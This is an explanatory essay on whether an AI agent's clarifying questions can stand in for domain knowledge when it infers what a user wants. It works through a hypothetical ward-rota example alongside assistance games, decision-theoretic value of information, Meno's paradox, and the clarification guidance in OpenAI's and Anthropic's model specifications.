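# Whether clarifying questions can substitute for domain knowledge when inferring user intent

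## What would it mean for questions to replace domain knowledge?

An AI agent is a computer program, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf. It can read files, run other software, send messages and hand back finished work. The person it acts for is its principal. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, uses "principals" in much the same sense, to mean those whose instructions a model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act.

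Principals rarely say everything they want. They take some of it for granted, and as Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AM-Bench*, they may lack the time or knowledge to spell a task out in full. A request is underspecified when it leaves out something the agent needs to do the task as the principal wants. How much a request leaves out depends on who receives it. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) therefore defines underspecification by the request together with the available context, so the same words can be enough in one setting but not in another. For example, "The usual, please" is a complete order in a café where the staff know the customer.

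Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formalize this idea in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* They treat a task as a set of variables, some with known values, together with constraints that link them and a target variable whose value the agent has to find. Let Ω be the set of all complete assignments of values that fit what the agent knows, and let Y(ω) be the target's value under the assignment ω. The task is underspecified if Y(ω₁) ≠ Y(ω₂) for some ω₁ and ω₂ in Ω, meaning that at least two answers are still possible. In their guessing-game example, an agent that knows only that an animal can swim cannot tell whether it is a penguin or a dolphin. They measure underspecification by k, the size of the smallest set of variables whose values would settle the target whatever those values turned out to be. This model fits real work only loosely, because a principal would usually accept many different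 results and reject many others. The agent therefore needs enough information to avoid the bad results, but seldom needs enough to single out one right answer.

A clarifying question is one the agent asks the principal, before or during a task, to find out what the principal wants. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' replies to requests that leave out details into three kinds: the agent asks, states an assumption and goes ahead, or goes ahead with no sign of having noticed the gap. Developers want their models both to ask and to get on with the task. OpenAI (2025) tells its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate", while its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents as expected to fill in details on their own. Anthropic wants Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.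 The model still has the hard task of working out which details it can safely fill in.

Someone who knows the field can fill in many of the details a request leaves out. Domain knowledge is what practitioners of a field generally know, such as its concepts, methods and usual standards. An agent without it might hope to compensate by asking good questions, since the principal is available and presumably knows what a good result looks like. How well this can work depends largely on what the agent is missing.

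### A rota for next month

In a hypothetical case, the manager of a British hospital ward with thirty nurses asks an agent to draw up next month's rota, which sets out who works which shift on which day. The agent has each nurse's contracted hours and date of qualification, and the number of nurses each shift requires. Researchers already give AI systems tasks like this. One test problem in *MAPLE* (2026) opens with a plain-language request for a one-week roster for 38 nurses over day, evening and night shifts.

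The agent does not know who is on leave. The missing information is a plain fact, and the manager has the dates in a diary, so the agent can get them by asking a one-line question.

It also has no information about what should give way when nurses' requests for particular shifts clash with a fair spread of nights and weekends. The manager may not know either until someone asks, because the preference forms while answering. Managers resolve this conflict differently. Booker, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *Nurse rostering*, interviewed 24 nurses who make the rosters at three hospitals in the Australian state of Victoria, and the share of requests they granted ranged from half to almost all. A manager in a focus group for *Developing nurse and midwife centred rostering principles using co-design* described taking experienced nurses off shifts they wanted and giving those shifts to junior staff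 to keep a workable mix of skills, and probably getting more complaints as a result.

The agent may also be ignorant of the rules on rest. Regulation 10 of Britain's Working Time Regulations, *Daily rest*, entitles a worker to at least eleven consecutive hours off in each 24-hour period of work. A late shift that ends at 21:30, followed by an early one at 07:00, leaves nine and a half. This is domain knowledge. It holds far beyond the one ward, and the agent could look it up without troubling the manager at all. (It has exceptions, though. HSE's *What breaks am I entitled to under the working time regulations?*, a page from the national regulator for workplace safety, mentions special circumstances in which the entitlement does not apply, such as work that needs continuity of service. Whether this ward relies on an exception is something the agent would have to find out from the ward.)

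Finally, two newly qualified nurses never share a night shift on this ward, though the rule is not written down. Everyone there follows it and would call it obvious, so it does not occur to the manager while typing the request. It is a local norm, a standard that holds in one workplace, team or project, often without any written record. General knowledge of nursing only partly helps an agent infer it. NHS England's *National preceptorship framework for nursing*, which covers support for nurses new to the profession, cites the principle that they should have protected learning time in their first year. A reader might therefore suspect that wards take some care over their newest nurses at night, but would not learn this ward's rule from the framework.

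A rota can fill every shift and give everyone their leave, yet break the pairing rule by putting the two least experienced nurses on the ward together one night. A similar problem occurs on AM-Bench, for which Huang and colleagues took 48 computer tasks and wrote versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. They tested these on 20 pairings of a language model with the software that operates it. When the constraints were unclear or absent, the agents finished the work almost as often as they did with full instructions (2.1 percentage points less), but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points. The scoring held agents to rules that the request no longer stated, which is harsh, though a ward manager would do much the same. Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so the fall measures the effect of unclear or missing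 constraints without any help from the principal.

AM-Bench sorts missing information by the part of the task it affects. For clarifying questions, it matters more where that information can be found, which might be the manager's diary, a public regulation, or a habit the whole ward shares. The information might also depend on a preference that hasn't formed yet.

### Local norms and tacit knowledge

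The pairing rule is made up, but real hospitals use similar ones. *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (Nabeshima, Banbara and colleagues, 2025) describes rota software for a Japanese hospital with about 760 nurses on 19 wards. Its rules keep certain pairs of nurses off the same shift and try to schedule novices with their mentors. In the intensive care unit, nurses may work six days in a row, but new hires only five.

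The researchers learned all this in stages. They began with a typical rota problem for Japanese hospitals, and the head nurses told them what to add and drop. Then, for about a year, they generated a rota every four weeks for the obstetrics and gynaecology ward and had its head nurse point out anything that looked unacceptable or unnatural. Nabeshima and colleagues report that the head nurses shared much of their explicit knowledge at the start, but that implicit knowledge often emerged only when they had a draft to object to.

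Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words, or cannot. The ward manager in the example could state the pairing rule in a few seconds if somebody brought it up, but a head nurse who finds a draft rota "unnatural" might struggle to say what is wrong with it. Anthropic's constitution has a related category, "background desiderata", for implicit standards that a user might not mention even if asked to spell out their final goals. Its example is a programmer who does not want the code back in a different programming language.

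Local norms can be written down. ELFT's *roster policy 3.3* (2022), from an NHS trust in London, requires every department to publish a staffing profile that includes its local rules, such as limits on how many staff may be on leave at once and requirements for Christmas. An agent with access to such a file could read the rules instead of asking about them. Knowledge common to a whole field, however, can go unspoken. *The Impact of Domain Knowledge on the Effectiveness of Requirements Engineering Activities*, a thesis about how software projects find out what a system must do, notes that issues obvious to domain experts can remain unmentioned.

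A principal can be the best available source on their own workplace but a poor source on their field, which matters for anyone who plans to rely on questions. None of the nurses whom Booker and colleagues interviewed had training from their employer in how to build a safe rota. They learned from a predecessor, who told them about colleagues' preferences and let them watch. Most could think of no training that would have helped, since each ward is different, and one described the work as knowing people's "likes and dislikes and arrangements that are in place." Yet most did not know their own hospital's policy on fatigue and only assumed that it had one.

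### Three claims of different strength

"Questions help" and "questions can take the place of knowledge" are easy to run together, and people who cite evidence for one sometimes mean the other. Three claims are in play:

1. The strong claim: an agent with no knowledge of a field can learn all it needs by asking.
2. The middle claim: an agent with general domain knowledge can learn the local norms by asking.
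3. The weak claim: questions improve results.

In the ward example, the strong claim would mean that an agent with no knowledge of rest periods or the need for a mix of skills on each shift could question the manager and produce a rota as good as an experienced rota-maker's. Under the middle claim, the agent already knows the rest rules and has an ordinary understanding of how wards run, but it has to ask questions to learn the pairing rule and anything else specific to this ward. Under the weak claim, the agent only needs to ask about leave so that it doesn't schedule anyone to work during their holiday.

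Each claim needs a different experiment. Comparing a model that may ask questions with the same model when it may not tests only the weak claim. Testing replacement requires comparing an agent that lacks the domain knowledge but can ask questions with one that already has the knowledge, on the same tasks. For the middle claim, the comparison should be with an agent that is given the local norms from the start. An agent could gain a great deal from asking and still perform well below either of these informed agents.

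Complete ignorance is an extreme case, at least for language models, whose training data includes a good deal about nursing and employment law. The strong claim matters more for fields with little public writing.

### Four conditions for a useful question

An agent must notice that it lacks information before it can ask a useful question. If it assumes the staff list and shift numbers are all there is to know, it will produce a rota without asking anything.

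A question must also target the right missing information. An agent might notice that the request lacks detail and ask what colours the manager would like for the day and night shifts. The question is clear and the manager can answer it, but the two new nurses may still end up on the same night. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) makes a similar distinction, treating when to ask and how to ask so that the reply recovers the missing information as two skills that a model has to learn together. For software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) also distinguishes between which pieces of missing information affect the result and which questions a user can answer.

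The answer also has to be correct. The manager will be right about the leave dates, but if asked about the minimum rest between shifts, a manager like those in Victoria might give the ward's usual practice instead of the rule. The agent would then be more confident but no better informed. An answer can also be out of date, or describe how the ward is supposed to run rather than how it actually runs.

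Last, the answer has to be worth the time it takes to get. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with information removed, sets the standard of asking only when the value of the information outweighs the burden of the interruption. Decision theory has a formula that combines all four conditions. The nurses in Victoria mostly had about a day a month to make a roster, though one said it took at least three. If an agent needs a day of the manager's answers, it hasn't saved the manager any time. A question about newly qualified nurses on nights might take ten seconds to answer, and whether it is worth asking depends on how likely the agent was to put two of them on the same shift and what could go wrong on the ward if it did.

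## Why might a generally helpful agent learn local standards by asking?

The case for relying on questions starts with the agent's motives. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Paul Christiano calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H when A "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition covers A's motives, not its knowledge or ability. Christiano compares the system to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants but may still misread an instruction or cause a side effect without knowing H would mind. Teaching the assistant more about H would make them better at the job but, in Christiano's terms, no more aligned. Similarly, an aligned agent could still produce a bad rota by putting two newly qualified nurses on the same night shift because it didn't know the ward's pairing rule.

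Christiano wants the definition of alignment read *de dicto*, meaning that the agent, A, has the goal "do whatever H wants", where H is the person it is helping. If A buys apples because it thinks H likes them, when H actually prefers oranges, A is still aligned but has a false belief about H's preferences.

One rota agent might aim to fill every shift and honour everyone's leave, because its developers took that to be what ward managers want. Learning about the pairing rule would not help it reach that goal, and following the rule would make the goal harder to reach. A second agent might aim to produce whatever rota the manager wants. It recognises that it doesn't fully know what that is and that the manager could tell it some of what it's missing. Knowing more would let it make a better rota, so it has a reason to ask even if nobody has told it to.

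Christiano likewise argues that an aligned system deciding whether to ask about apples and oranges would consider how much the choice matters to H, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. It could misjudge any of these. For example, it might not understand when H is happy to be interrupted, and so fail to ask when it should.

Domain knowledge helps with all of these judgements. Someone who has worked on wards knows that the mix of staff on at night matters a lot, and that a manager will probably tolerate a question about it. An equally well-meaning agent without that background could use its one question to ask about the colour scheme. Under Christiano's definition, that is a failure of knowledge rather than alignment, which is a reasonable way to divide up a research field but doesn't help the manager.

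### Assistance games

Game theory makes the argument precise. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), models help as a Markov game between a human, H, and a robot, R, in which what happens next depends only on the current state of the world and the players' current actions. Both players receive the same reward, r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the players' actions, and θ represents what the human cares about. θ stays fixed as the state changes, and only the human knows it. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of θ, and the human knows that distribution too.

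Researchers now usually call these games assistance games. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process, in which a decision-maker cannot see part of the state and acts on probabilities that it updates as evidence comes in. Here, the robot cannot see θ. Since the players share one reward, both gain when the robot's beliefs about θ become more accurate. The human therefore has an incentive to teach and the robot to learn, although neither has teaching or learning as a goal.

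In such a game, asking a question is an action like any other. It carries a small penalty, but the human's reply depends on θ and so gives the robot evidence about it. The robot should ask when the reply could improve its later actions enough to outweigh the penalty, so the designer does not have to add a rule about asking when unsure.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares this approach with systems that first learn what the human wants and then act. An assistant that learns and acts together can start with the parts of a task that are the same under every plausible θ. In the paper's example, a robot has to bake a pie without knowing which filling the human wants. It can make the dough while the human is busy and ask about the filling later. A rota agent could likewise settle the shifts that no open question affects while the manager is in a meeting.

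### One question about night shifts

Suppose the rota agent is considering just two hypotheses about the ward. Either the manager wants newly qualified nurses kept apart at night, to which the agent gives probability *p*, or the manager doesn't mind. If the agent ignores a rule that exists, the manager spends 60 minutes repairing the rota. If it applies a rule that doesn't exist, some nurses needlessly lose shifts they asked for, and the manager spends 15 minutes on their complaints. Asking takes one minute of the manager's time and gets a correct answer. (The numbers are invented, and they leave out any risk to patients.)

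| The agent's choice | Cost if the rule exists | Cost if it does not | Expected cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the rule | 60 | 0 | 60*p* |
| Apply the rule | 0 | 15 | 15(1 − *p*) |
| Ask first | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At *p* = 0.1, ignoring the rule loses 6 minutes on average and applying it loses 13.5, so the agent should ask. The same holds whenever *p* is between 1/60 and 14/15, or roughly 2% and 93%. Below that range, the rule is too unlikely to justify taking a minute of the manager's time, and above it, the agent may as well apply the rule without asking.

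The agent has a reason to ask only if it is uncertain about the rule. If *p* is zero, asking has no value to the agent, and an agent that has never thought of the rule will act as though *p* were zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game avoids this problem because the robot starts with a distribution over the possible reward functions. Real agents aren't given the possibilities in advance, and whether they can ask about a standard they have never considered is a separate and harder question.

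The game also idealises the manager. A human who played it optimally would realise that the agent had never heard of the pairing rule and would mention it in the request, but the manager did not mention it.

A real manager doesn't always know θ either. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* describes an assistance game based on the fact that people often don't know their preferences in advance. The human chooses among N actions, each with its own distribution of rewards, and learns about those rewards while the assistant tries to infer what the human wants. The ward manager is in a similar position when weighing requested shifts against a fair spread of nights. If the manager answers a question about this before seeing a draft schedule, the answer may change once they see one.

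An agent can also learn θ by observing what the human does. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games, in which the human sees something about the world that the assistant cannot, and the assistant sees only the human's actions. They measure performance by "assistance regret", the gap between the total reward from the interactions and what the best joint strategies would have earned in hindsight. Rotas recur too, so an agent could learn the pairing rule by noticing which names the manager moves, much as the Yamanashi developers learned from objections to their drafts. But the agent can learn from a correction only after the manager has found and fixed a bad rota, whereas a good question could have prevented the mistake.

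This mathematics does not show that today's language models behave like the robot in the game. *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method that rewards a model for responses people prefer. A model trained on human feedback will ask questions for the same reasons as the robot only if it has learned to track its uncertainty about what the user wants. Experiments are needed to determine whether models do this.

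### What a language model already knows

An agent that wanted to help but knew nothing about hospitals would struggle to learn local standards by asking. Thirty nurses make 435 possible pairs. Asking about each pair, at ten seconds a question, would take the manager more than an hour and would settle only who may work with whom. The agent could instead ask a single question, whether any nurses should be kept apart, but it would first need some idea that wards do this.

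Language models usually have that idea from their training data, and they can look up more. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements, has a 24 November entry about versions of OpenAI's models for healthcare. With web search on, these can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find. Such an index might help with a question about treatment, but no index is likely to cover the habits of a particular ward.

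General knowledge fills some gaps, so the agent never has to ask about the eleven-hour rest period. It also helps the agent anticipate what sort of local rules to expect. An agent that had read about Yamanashi's pairing of novices with mentors would have good reason to set *p* well above zero for a pairing rule on a British ward. It still wouldn't know whether this ward has such a rule, but it would know enough to ask, and the manager could answer in seconds.

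This is the most persuasive version of the case for questions, but it supports only the middle claim, that an agent can learn local norms by asking, and not the strong one. The agent asks good questions because it already knows the field, so its success is evidence that good questions depend on knowledge, not that they can replace it. The scope of the middle claim depends on how much of a workplace's practice someone who knew the field could have guessed at. Such a person could fairly easily guess at a pairing rule for new nurses, but would be much less likely to guess that two particular senior nurses never work Sundays together because of a quarrel nine years ago. A broad question about who should be kept apart might still uncover that rule.

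### Agreements with gaps

The main theoretical objection comes from the economics of contracts. Economists and lawyers have long studied the principal-agent problem, which arises when one person acts for another and their interests or information differ. One ideal solution is a complete contingent contract, which would specify what the agent must do in every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, observe that contracts between people are usually incomplete, and may have to be. They see a close parallel in AI, where the reward that designers specify differs from what the people affected value. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) also compares incomplete contracts to misspecified rewards.

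People manage with incomplete contracts because a structure outside the contract, including shared norms, supports the agreement and fills its gaps. For example, a hospital that hires a clerk to draw up rotas does not write into the job description that the clerk mustn't give the worst nights to whoever complained last month. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that alignment researchers try to build AI that can replicate the cognitive processes humans use to connect an incomplete contract to this structure.

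If that is right, relying on questions alone would be difficult. The manager's request is short because the manager assumes that whoever receives it shares many unstated norms. An agent that lacked those norms would have to learn them by asking. Answering all its questions would be much like writing a complete contract one clause at a time, which people have good reasons not to do.

The objection is strongest against an agent that brings no norms of its own. Such agents were a natural worry in 2018, when the standard picture was a machine pursuing a reward function. A language model trained on a vast amount of human writing has already encountered many of the norms people use to fill gaps, and would not need to be told that punishing complainers is wrong. People also rely partly on asking to connect an agreement to the customs around it. A nurse who transfers to a new ward knows the profession's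 norms and asks about local practice, such as whether handover happens at the bedside, and colleagues don't take the question as a sign that the nurse doesn't know nursing.

The reply works better for norms that many workplaces share, since people have written about those, than for the customs of one ward. The transferred nurse can also learn local customs by watching colleagues, as the roster-makers in Victoria did, or by overhearing a complaint or noticing a raised eyebrow. An agent that receives only a typed request and a staff list has to rely far more on its questions. So the objection seems to defeat the strong claim but not the middle one, provided that the agent already knows many shared norms and has few enough left to learn that it can ask about them.

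### What developers tell their models

Since OpenAI first published its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, the defaults have included "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" (*Introducing the Model Spec*). In September 2025 the company added a principle that an agent may act only where the user has agreed, explicitly or implicitly, to the actions, subgoals and costs. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) compare this to a consultant working under a scope of work.

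OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026 and reorganised it around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), this means understanding what users, developers and OpenAI itself want and value, and using judgement where that understanding is incomplete. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes a passage on two ways to go wrong. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in "the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate", while one that privately decides what people really want substitutes its own judgement for theirs. Asking a clarifying question is one way to avoid both errors. On the ward, an agent that followed instructions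 only literally would break the pairing rule, while one that relied on its own judgement might impose its own theory of how to treat new nurses.

The Spec's examples show more clearly when OpenAI wants the model to ask. In one that thezvi reproduces, a user asks for chicken pad Thai from a nearby restaurant for under $20. The model has access to an old order confirmation in which the user told another restaurant about a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to find a restaurant and then, before ordering, ask whether to add a note about the allergy. It considers it a mistake either to order without mentioning the allergy to the user or to add the note without asking.

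Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes several more cases. If a user once told the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse and now wants a chocolate fondant, the model should ask one simple question and order the fondant once the user confirms. If the same user wants cupcakes for their child's class, the model should not ask anything. It also should not ask which company a marketing plan is for when earlier conversations have covered the user's three restaurants. Before booking a business trip to London, it should propose limits of $4,000 and 24 hours to book everything, and then keep to them. A model with permission to pay a supplier's regular bills under $5,000 should still stop if the supplier's bank details change.

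These answers are sensible, but in each example where the model should check with the user, it can already see the reason for checking. It has the old email or the earlier instruction, or it can see that the bank details have changed. The ward manager's request contains no such clue to the pairing rule. thezvi makes the related complaint that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Pad Thai normally comes with crushed peanuts, and someone with a severe allergy would be unlikely to order it.

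OpenAI also allows a model to state its assumptions instead of asking a question, which demands less of the user. In an example that Infobae reports, a model helping someone compare job offers may rely on priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. A rota agent could add a line at the top of its draft saying that it has let newly qualified nurses share night shifts. The manager would spot the problem at once, without having to answer questions beforehand, but the agent would still need to think of the issue before it could write the line. The revised Spec also includes a principle about following relevant social norms, which is close to what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought AI would need.

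Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should both respect background desiderata and ask about genuine ambiguity. The pairing rule shows how an agent could ask about every genuine ambiguity and still miss a background desideratum. "Draw up next month's rota" is not ambiguous in any ordinary sense, since the manager and the agent would agree about what every word means. An agent that asked only when a phrase was unclear would therefore never ask about the new nurses.

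OpenAI has acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec, CNA reports. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* examines the system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026. The card, which is OpenAI's published report on testing the model, covers sandboxes and the avoidance of actions that destroy data. It contains no clear evaluation of whether the model pauses for clarification or approval when it should.

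## Can an agent ask about a standard it has never heard of?

An agent that has never come across anything like the ward's pairing rule seems to have no reason to ask about it. Plato's dialogue *Meno* raises this puzzle. After he and Socrates fail several times to define virtue, Meno asks, in the translation reprinted in Oklahoma State University's *Unit 3*, "how will you enquire, Socrates, into that which you do not know?" He adds that Socrates would have no way to recognise the answer even if he found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma in which people have no need to inquire into what they know, and cannot inquire into what they don't know because they don't know what to look for.

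According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *The Possibility of Inquiry*, its author, the philosopher Gail Fine, finds two objections to the idea that someone can inquire into a thing they know nothing about. The targeting objection is that they have nothing to aim the inquiry at. The recognition objection is that they could not tell when they had found it. Fine accepts both for a person whose mind is a complete blank on the subject, but most people who lack knowledge still have some true beliefs, and those are enough to begin with. The reviewer doubts that this was Plato's whole answer, but it could still be a good one.

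Socrates illustrates his reply by questioning an enslaved boy about geometry. The boy knows what a square is but not how to draw one with twice the area. He first doubles the side, which gives four times the area, then tries one and a half times the side, and finally admits that he doesn't know. Socrates draws some diagonals and asks a few more questions, and the boy reaches the right answer. But Socrates relies on his knowledge of geometry to choose every question, whereas the rota agent has to question someone who knows more than it does.

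### What a question takes for granted

Many philosophers hold that people should not inquire into a question when they already know the answer. Willard-Kyle, in *The Knowledge Norm for Inquiry*, adds that people should inquire only if they know that the question has a true, complete and direct answer. A direct answer accepts what the question presupposes, so "There was no party" is not a direct answer to "Who was at the party?"

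Willard-Kyle gives three arguments. Some questions, such as why the sun sets in the east, seem wrong to ask because they have no true answer. Others sound odd when the speaker admits not knowing whether what the question presupposes is true, as in "I don't know whether there is a party, but when is the party?" And people can show off by asking questions, which would be hard to explain if a question revealed only ignorance.

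Willard-Kyle also imagines someone with no idea of the relative sizes of the four inner planets who wonders whether Earth or Mars is the largest. Earth is, so the question has a true answer, but it was still a poor question because, for all the person knew, the largest could have been Mercury or Venus. An agent makes a similar mistake if it asks the manager to choose between two rota policies without knowing whether the ward uses either.

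An agent can form a question about a norm it doesn't know. "Does this ward keep any nurses apart at night?" has a true answer whether or not the rule exists, since "no" is a direct reply. The agent can know this without knowing the rule, because it needs only the ideas of a nurse, a night shift and keeping people apart. It already has these ideas, but it has no reason to combine them.

Willard-Kyle also concedes that questions with false presuppositions can be useful, because people correct them. Suppose the agent asks which of the two newly qualified nurses should take charge on Tuesday night. The question wrongly assumes that they can share the shift. The manager will probably reply that they can't, and the agent would then learn the rule, though only by luck.

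### Sixty students and a text editor

In *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough*, Miyake and Norman (1978) describe an early experiment on how prior knowledge affects the questions people ask. They had noticed that beginners at a computing seminar asked few questions while more expert programmers came to dominate the discussion. They predicted that learners would ask the most questions when the material was a little beyond what they knew, and fewer when it was far too hard or too easy.

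The subjects were 60 undergraduates with little or no knowledge of computers or text editors. Half of them first spent 25 to 50 minutes learning three commands of a simple editor. All 60 then read a manual for a different editor, NED, in thirty short steps. Half of each group had an easy manual, which used everyday language and started from concrete examples. The other half had a technical manual, which started from abstract concepts. The students said their questions and thoughts aloud, but the experimenter never answered, so that everyone had the same information.

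| Mean number of questions per student | Easy manual | Hard manual |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 20.9 | 16.2 |
| Students with training | 6.5 | 19.1 |

As predicted, novices asked more questions than trained students about the easy manual and fewer about the hard one. Norman (2015), in *In memory of Naomi Miyake*, remarks that anyone who has read the paper's title, which continues "to know what is not known", doesn't need to read the paper. But the counts support a weaker claim than the title makes. Novices with the hard manual still asked about 16 questions each, only three fewer than trained students, and the numbers varied widely within both groups. The difference became statistically significant once Miyake and Norman adjusted for how much each student had talked while learning an unfamiliar board game.

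So the novices still asked questions despite their ignorance. It is harder to say whether the questions were good, because nobody answered them and the students did not go on to use the editor. One of the paper's sample questions is "Is NED a person?" The students also had an advantage that the rota agent lacks. A manual that mentions a "buffer" prompts a reader to ask what a buffer is, but the manager's request doesn't mention keeping nurses apart. Experiments with requirements analysts, who interview customers about the software they need, are closer to the agent's situation.

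### When the right hypothesis is missing

The same difficulty arises for an agent that chooses its questions by calculation. Let H be the set of hypotheses it entertains about what the manager wants. The value of asking a question q is

V(q) = Σₐ P(a) · max_d E[u(d) | a] − max_d E[u(d)] − c

where a ranges over the possible answers, d over the rotas the agent could hand in, u(d) is how good rota d is for the manager, and c is the cost of asking. The agent works out every probability and expectation from H.

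Suppose H has two members: either the manager puts nurses' requests first, or the manager puts an even spread of nights first. Under both hypotheses, no nurses need to be kept apart, so the agent is certain that the answer would be "no" if it asked whether any do. That answer would not change its beliefs or its choice of rota, so the first two terms are equal and V(q) = −c. The agent therefore judges that asking would waste the manager's time, even though this is the only question that would lead to an acceptable rota.

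Worse, the agent may misread evidence about the rule. Its draft puts both new nurses on Tuesday night, and the manager replaces one with an experienced colleague who happens to have had few nights. If the agent started out thinking its two hypotheses were equally likely, and it thinks this swap is three times as likely under the hypothesis that the manager wants an even spread as under the other, it now believes there is a 75% chance that the manager wants an even spread. Next month it turns down more requests and may well put the new nurses together again.

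*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that makes this mistake. A person pushes the arm to keep it away from their body. The robot's list of things people might care about includes distance from the table but not distance from the person, so it interprets the push as a request to move closer to the table. Tracking uncertainty does not help, because the robot only compares its hypotheses with each other and never checks whether any of them is right. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) makes the same criticism of methods that maintain a full probability distribution over objectives.

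A longer list could fix this, but only if somebody thought to include forbidden pairs, which is the knowledge the agent was missing. The list could cover every possible pairing rule and still be shorter than the one in *AssistanceZero*, which tackles a house-building game in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The 435 pairs among thirty nurses allow about 10¹³¹ different sets of pairs to keep apart.

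The list of possible goals can also change and grow during a conversation. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends assistance games to allow this. In its system, GOOD, a language model proposes new goals after each exchange, discards unlikely ones and ranks the rest. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) adds evidence from what the person does, and reports better results than GOOD when goals are left open. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) also uses large pretrained models to infer goals, for robots that share control with a human. These systems can go beyond a fixed list because they draw on what a pretrained model has already learned about the goals people have.

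Economists had a related problem modeling people who have never thought of a possibility. In the standard model, an agent knows that an event has occurred if the event holds in every state of the world the agent considers possible. *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) describes a 1998 proof by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini that models of this type cannot represent unawareness except trivially. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) shows that slightly weakening one of the proof's axioms removes the impossibility. One can read its model as treating awareness as awareness of yes-or-no questions. On that reading, an agent unaware of the pairing rule lacks both the question "May these two work together?" and its answer.

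### Asking openly

An agent can reserve some probability for a catch-all, "something I haven't thought of". London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, give a formal reason to investigate it. In their model, an agent splits an option into finer versions by drawing a distinction it had not considered before. They prove that a split that uses no resources has strictly positive expected value if the agent's current valuation of the option equals the value it expects to assign after the split, and if it gives some probability to the finer versions differing in value. The agent doesn't need to know the distinction in advance. It gains because it can then pick the better version instead of accepting a mixture of the two.

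London and Mohseni write about agents who clarify their own options and values, so applying their result to another person's wishes goes beyond what they show. But the same arithmetic is easy to apply. Suppose the agent sees a 10% chance that its rota will break an important rule it hasn't thought of, which would take up an hour of the manager's time. If an open question has a 50% chance of reminding the manager of the rule, asking saves 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 minutes on average, so it is worth asking if that takes less than 3 minutes. When each investigation takes a fixed amount of effort and the expected gains keep shrinking, London and Mohseni's rule is to continue until the next gain would be worth less than the effort.

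"What would make you reject this rota?" is a question of this sort. To ask it, the agent only needs to know that workplaces have rules nobody mentions, and roughly how often these matter. An agent can therefore aim a question at whatever it is missing without knowing what that is, which is the best reply to the argument from Meno's paradox, at least as far as targeting goes.

Recognising what the answer means is harder. Miyake and Norman write that asking a question takes enough knowledge to formulate it and to interpret the response. The manager might answer, "Anything with a poor skill mix on nights." An agent that knows nursing will suspect that this covers two newly qualified nurses on one shift, and can check. Without that knowledge, an agent may conclude that it has met the condition because every shift has the right number of nurses. It could ask what "skill mix" means, and then what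 counts as poor, but each question takes more of the manager's time, and the agent must first realise that it hasn't understood. A language model will usually know the phrase, but in a field with little public writing, an open question could produce an answer that the model wrongly thinks it understands.

The manager also has to think of the rule. A general question does little to remind them of it, and structured interview methods exist partly to supply better prompts.

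### Checklists, past mistakes and drafts

A checklist prompts the manager's memory by naming things. An agent that knew nothing about wards could read out "Are there people who should not work together?" from an experienced rota-maker's list and learn the pairing rule at once. The domain knowledge comes from the list's author rather than the agent. This is a good way to equip an agent, but it doesn't help with a standard that the author also missed.

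A small experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests that accuracy depends heavily on whether the list includes the right item. On 30 multiple-choice questions, their best method always picked the correct answer when the 20 candidates were guaranteed to include it. When a model generated ten candidates without that guarantee, the same method got 33% right. The two versions also differed in other ways, and quiz answers differ from a manager's wishes, so the size of the drop isn't a reliable estimate for checklists. Adding an item such as "Is there anything this list has left out?" would help, but it brings back the difficulties of open questions.

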